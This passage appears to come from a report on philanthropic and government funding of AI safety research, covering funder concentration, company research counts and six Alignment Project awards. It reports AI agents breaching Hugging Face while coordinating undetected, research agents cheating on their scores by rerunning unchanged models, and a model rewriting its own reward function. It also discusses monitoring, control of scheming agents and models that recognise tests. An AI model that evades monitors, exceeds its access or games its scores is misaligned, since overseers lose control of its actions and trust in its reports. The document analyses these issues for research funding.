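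Matching pledges can also fail to attract new donors in a field with so few funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of one research non-profit. If one of them offers to match money that another already planned to give, the non-profit gets more money but no new donors.

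### How the calls compare

| | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call | AI Safety Fund's last open round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 21 listed areas, with some room for others | Listed problems among multiple agents | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content |
| Eligibility | Newcomers and experts, including people starting organisations | Anyone in any country, with or without an institution | Winners included universities, non-profits and companies |
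| Speed | First reply in two weeks, decision about two months after a full proposal | Final decisions due by May 2025 | Winners announced 11 months after the last deadline |
| Public record | Pages on individual grants | Recipient, amount and purpose of each grant | Recipients, project titles and a combined total |

Private funders can move faster than the Alignment Project, which announced its winners about five months after its deadline. The true gap in speed is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the Alignment Project may have told its winners long before it told the public. Part of Coefficient Giving's speed comes from asking fewer people, and when only two people have to agree, their particular expertise can decide the result. In the medical school experiment, scores for the same proposal depended on how close the reviewer's own work was to its subject.

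The foundation's list is the most useful of these records, because anyone can use it to check how much of the foundation's money went to theory. None of the three records shows what the rejected applicants proposed, so outsiders can't tell whether theorists applied and were rejected or didn't apply.

### Whose idea of safety

Private donors pay for some work that governments would find awkward. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. A government that wants a thriving AI industry is unlikely to pay people to argue for these measures, and AI companies have even less reason to.

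The advantage is much less clear for the theory project. The Alignment Project also paid for theory with no obvious buyer, while Open Philanthropy's call discouraged conceptual research. The Cooperative AI Foundation offered money for problems like the theorist's, but so did the UK's systemic safety grants.

A few funders also provide most of the private money. The bulletin's estimates, which are rough and may count some money twice, imply that Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025. Its share should fall in 2026 as other funders give more, but the bulletin's forecasts imply that Coefficient Giving, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation would together provide about 90% of the total. More donors wouldn't necessarily mean more independent opinions, since Coefficient Giving advises dozens of donors.

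One researcher, commenting on Mendel's post, argues that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lack a good understanding of the hardest problems in alignment and therefore rarely fund work on them. The researcher thinks the organisation could fund such work, and that one well-chosen new grantmaker would make a large difference. Coefficient Giving says it expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff, which is welcome, but the staff still decide which disagreements are reasonable.

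Smaller funders make researchers somewhat less dependent on the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. In 2023, four people with budgets from the grant platform Manifund gave $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, so Coefficient Giving ended up backing a group that others had helped to start. Manifund chose this example to raise money and doesn't say how many similar grants failed, but the example does show that a researcher can get started without first convincing Coefficient Giving.

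Much of the new money may also come from people who got rich from AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expects most of it to flow through Coefficient Giving, which it calls a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. An audit tool that caught OpenAI breaking a promise could reduce the value of that stake. Coefficient Giving wants a scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors, which suggests that it isn't avoiding such work so far. The theorem about trading agents wouldn't lower the value of anyone's shares, so the main risk to its funding is that none of these few funders thinks it matters.

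## What AI companies already research

A grant adds nothing if an AI company would have done the same work anyway, so a funder needs to know what the companies are doing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the safety research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

The review included a paper if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author worked at one of them. The paper also had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This excluded research on protecting society from AI, which the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants fund. The review included 80 papers and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 categories.

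| Category | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable in unusual situations and under attack | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
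| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce models' tendency to acquire power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of bad behaviour, such as deception, and test remedies on them | 1 |
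| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback makes chatbots much more helpful, so companies have a strong reason to work on it. They have less reason to work on curbing power-seeking, because that research might also restrain the planning and persistence that an AI agent needs to do jobs such as managing a supply chain.

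Companies' incentives also vary within a research category. They can use existing feedback methods now, but debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, needs years more research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods that benefit them quickly. A funder that saw 31 papers on human feedback and excluded the whole category would therefore miss work like debate.

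They predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and that progress might be slow without outside money. The theory project on trading agents belongs to multi-agent safety, where they found no company papers. They also found none on control but left it out of this prediction, presumably because they expected companies to become more interested in it.

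A funder may also have good reason to support research that companies already do. Developers have an incentive to design safety tests that their own models will pass, so Delaney and colleagues think governments and philanthropists should consider funding such tests regardless of how much companies spend on them. Developers may already have something like the audit tool for their own use, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it.

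### What the count misses

Companies may be doing research in a category even if they have published no papers on it. They keep some safety work secret because publishing it would help competitors or attackers, and Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness. For example, a company that builds a misuse filter won't publish a guide to how it works. Its engineers may also fix a fault and release the new version without writing a paper.

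The count also leaves out most of the work that companies pay outsiders to do. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says the companies' AI Safety Fund funded Apollo Research, which tests AI models, to build monitors that detect scheming AI agents. A paper from that grant would normally have an Apollo researcher as its first author, so it would not count as company research.

Another problem is that every paper counts equally, whether it took a week or two years. For the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents write 1,601 short papers, one for each training method the agents proposed. A count like Delaney's would include the whole study as one paper at most.

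The counts for the smallest categories depend on how a few papers are classified. Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. They discuss it under power-seeking but note that it overlaps with model organisms. Moving one such paper into model organisms would double that category's count.

Delaney and colleagues deliberately ignored the values of company employees because it is unclear how values affect the choice of research, but those values may well matter. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a team at the company that works to prevent future AI systems from causing catastrophes, such as mass loss of life. Customers hardly demand this work today, so a funder that looked only at commercial incentives would underestimate what Anthropic does.

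### Changes since 2024

Parts of the earlier count are now out of date. It included no papers on control, but Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by OpenAI's Mia Glaese, of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Monitoring is one of the main ways to control a model that may be untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues also trained models against deception and power-seeking, which had only three papers each in the count.

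It is less clear how much AI companies research multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind helped launch the 2026 call on the subject, so at least one developer now thinks it is worth funding. But the call funds outside researchers and doesn't show that the company is doing more of this work itself. The theorist would still need a grant, though part of it might now come from a company.

These examples can't show how companies now divide their effort. A funder could track this with fairly little work by repeating the count every year, because Delaney and colleagues published their code and their list of papers. An error in the code made their first version miss some relevant papers, so the funder should check the results by hand. It should also include the grants that companies give to outsiders.

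### What experts want

Experts often want the same things as customers, so a list of expert priorities doesn't reliably show which research lacks a commercial market. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They wanted better ways to stop attackers from hijacking AI agents with hidden instructions. Companies that sell agents have a strong reason to pay for this research, because worries about security make businesses reluctant to use agents.

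In other cases, research is only part of what is needed. The participants thought the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children was fairly mature, and that the main obstacles were getting developers to adopt common safeguards and making those safeguards hard to remove. A research call could help make the safeguards harder to remove, but it would do little to get developers to adopt them.

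Safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, looks more like a real gap. The participants wanted ways to remove dangerous knowledge from these models so that nobody could easily train it back in. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on any kind of unlearning. Developers that keep their models on their own servers have less need for such methods because they can block dangerous requests and ban users. The methods are needed when a developer gives its model away, but other people would bear most of the harm from misuse.

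The participants also wanted society to prepare better for misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Delaney and colleagues did not count such research, so their table can't show whether companies neglect it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered neglect more directly when it chose topics for the Alignment Project, deliberately focusing on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates (*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*). This criterion is closer to what a funder needs, but safety researchers may overlook a subject that product teams work on every day.

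### How the commercial boundary moves

A project's private value and its cost can both change quickly.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, the agents had coordinated undetected for about three months and also breached part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An incident like that can make research on monitoring groups of agents commercially necessary.

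Suppose a monitoring system costs £5 million to develop, and a breach would cost the developer £100 million in lost business and legal claims. If the developer thinks the system would lower the chance of a breach from 2% to 1%, the system is worth only £1 million to the company, which won't pay for it. If the developer concludes after a real breach that the chance was 15% and the system would cut it to 5%, the system is worth £10 million, more than it costs. These figures are invented, but they show how a company's estimate of a risk can decide whether research needs a grant.

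The breach probably gives companies less reason to take on the theory project, since no single developer would bear the losses from collusion between different companies' agents. Companies are therefore likely to take over research on controlling their own agents much sooner than research on how rival companies' agents interact.

The cost of research can also fall. Chen and colleagues used AI agents, powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included lying under pressure and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them out and sharing the results. On each test, a method's score was

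(new result − starting result) / (perfect result − starting result).

If a model was honest 60% of the time and training raised this to 80%, the method scored 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

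The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods for each behaviour, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for a researcher's eight hours, although this excludes the cost of training the small models.

The agents may also be useful for commercial products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

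A call that pays people to improve models' scores on existing tests therefore looks much less worthwhile than it did in 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests while agents search for methods. Calls could concentrate on problems that have no test, where agents have no score to improve, and on research whose success people find hard to judge, which the study doesn't cover. Someone also has to watch the agents, which cheated on 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by re-running an unchanged model to get a lucky score.

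Cheaper research can make a grant unnecessary. If agents cut the cost of the audit tool from £400,000 to £200,000, its developer, who values it at £250,000, would build it without a grant. The theory project is worth only £20,000 to the theorist, so its cost would have to fall by 95% before the theorist would do it without one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents could prove theorems.

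### Six awards from the Alignment Project

A funder can apply this reasoning to a single project by asking whether a company would gain from the result and could stop its rivals from sharing the gain. It can then check whether companies visibly do similar work and whether the applicant could have found other funding. The table gives answers for six Alignment Project awards, judged from short public descriptions. The six are not a random sample, since the UK institute chose three of them as showcases.

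| Award | Would a company gain? | Could it keep the gain? | Similar company work? | Other money? | Did the grant cause the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, guarantees for groups of agents | Yes, for its own agents | Hardly | Little | Some | Fairly likely |
| Bergemann and Morris, economics of AI control | A little | No | Little | Probably | Unclear |
| Silverstein and Ganguli, predictable training | Yes | Yes, by keeping it secret | Probably, unpublished | Probably | Only the safety part |
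| Jiang, rare failures | Yes | Partly | Some interest | Possibly | Partly |
| ELLIS Institute, models that recognise tests | Yes | Partly | Yes | Possibly | Partly |
| LawZero, Scientist AI | Perhaps, as a monitor | Yes, by selling it | Little | Probably | Probably only sped it up |

Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto has the best case for funding. Jin plans to use game theory to prove that groups of AI agents will stay under control, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is providing $165,000 for the first year. Like the theorem about trading agents, a published proof would be free for every developer to use. But Jin might have found money elsewhere, since Jin already holds a CIFAR research chair and the companies' AI Safety Fund has supported related work at the same university.

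Research by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris also has little commercial value. The AI Security Institute says they will model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. With Andrew Koh, they have since written a working paper on how to govern an agent whose abilities and aims people can't fully observe. The paper's title is very similar to the grant's, but that doesn't show that the grant led to the paper. A company probably wouldn't have done this work, but the economists already have university salaries and might have done it without the grant. The grant matters most if it persuaded them to work on AI instead of another subject.

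Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have the weakest case. To make training more predictable, they are working on an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training. Faster training would immediately save developers money, so AI companies almost certainly do similar research and have good reason to keep it secret. Silverstein had also helped develop the method before the award. The project's other aim is to find out whether predictable training helps people steer models towards safer behaviour. That work is less obviously profitable, and the institute could have funded it alone.

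Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Other fields already have statistical tools for such problems, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute where Jiang is a fellow. If a model fails once in a million requests, a developer that runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The same model would fail about ten times a day if it handled ten million daily requests.

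Developers would like better estimates of rare risks, which Chen and colleagues list among the things that automated safety research needs. The case for a grant is that a public method for making these estimates would let outsiders compare companies' models. A developer has little reason to pay for such a method if its own model might rank last.

A developer can't rely on its safety tests if a model behaves well only when it notices them. Companies already take this problem seriously, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made larger models better at spotting tests. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) has a two-year grant for five people to study full time how models recognise tests. The team has promised to release its tools for anyone to use, which a company might not have done.

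LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is harder to judge. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a highly intelligent system with few ways to act on the world and little drive to pursue goals. AI companies earn money from agents that act and pursue goals, so they have little reason to make this system their main product, though they might buy it to monitor their agents. But LawZero would surely have worked on its central idea without the grant, and Bengio's reputation presumably helps it raise money.

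Company researchers could correct some of these guesses. A funder could ask them in confidence, ideally before making an award, whether their company is already doing similar work. But a company that wants someone else to fund the work has a reason to say it isn't.
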